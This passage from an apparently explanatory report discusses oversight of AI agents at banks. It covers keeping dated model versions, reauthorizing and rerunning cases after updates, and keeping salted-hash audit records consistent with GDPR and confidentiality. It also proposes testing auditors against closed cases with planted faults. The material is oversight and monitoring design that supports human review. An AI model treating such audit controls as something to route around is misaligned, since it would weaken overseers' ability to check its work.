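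How easily a bank can preserve a model depends on the model's size and who runs it. The credit model in Study 3 consists of a handful of numbers, so a lender should have no trouble keeping it. An open language model with eight billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and the bank would also need to keep compatible software and hardware. A bank can't copy a model that runs only on the supplier's computers, but it can ask for a dated version and try to negotiate how long the supplier will keep it available. If the supplier refuses, Han recommends that the bank run a model locally or give the agent less authority.

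Han would also require new authorization whenever the model, the arrangement of agents or the supplier's controls change. Three updates in 185 days come to about six a year. Suppose the bank reruns 500 closed cases after each update and 9% of the verdicts change, as in Study 1. If a reviewer spends half an hour on each of the 45 changed cases, six updates would take about 135 hours a year, which is modest for a large lender. The reviewer should judge whether each change is an improvement instead of requiring the new model to match the old one. The bank should also rerun the planted-error tests on its reviewers, since they may have learned to spot mistakes that the new model no longer makes.

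Detailed records conflict with data minimization, the GDPR rule that a company may keep only the personal data it needs. Dunning's file includes payments by four strangers who sent money to the same account. A bank can keep their data outside the hash chain and put only its fingerprints in the chain. After deleting the data, the bank can still verify the chain, but nobody can check what the agent read. Fingerprints of short entries need extra protection, because a computer can quickly fingerprint every income up to $10,000 and find the match. The bank can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each entry before calculating its fingerprint, and it can delete that number along with the data.

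Confidentiality limits who may read the record. If the agent drafted a suspicious activity report about Dunning, the record reveals it. A loan officer who later considers her for an overdraft should not have access to that part, and neither should an outside company that stores the bank's logs. An external auditor who holds only the daily fingerprint learns nothing about her.

### Auditors have barely tested these records

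Ren and colleagues found only two studies of trading agents that addressed audit, incident review or examination by a supervisor. Work on audit trails outside trading has mostly focused on building them. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a working prototype and leaves the study of how auditors and regulators use such trails to future research. Dai and colleagues came closest to testing records with human readers, but the readers were volunteers the researchers knew, and the records came from coding tasks.

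A bank could run the missing test by giving its internal auditors a mix of sound closed cases and closed cases with known faults, such as an ignored tax return or an approval with no matching entry in the approval system. Half the auditors would get the usual case file and the other half the full execution record. The bank could then compare how many faults each group found, how many sound cases it wrongly questioned and how long it took. The auditors with the full record might do worse if the ignored tax return is hidden among hundreds of routine entries.
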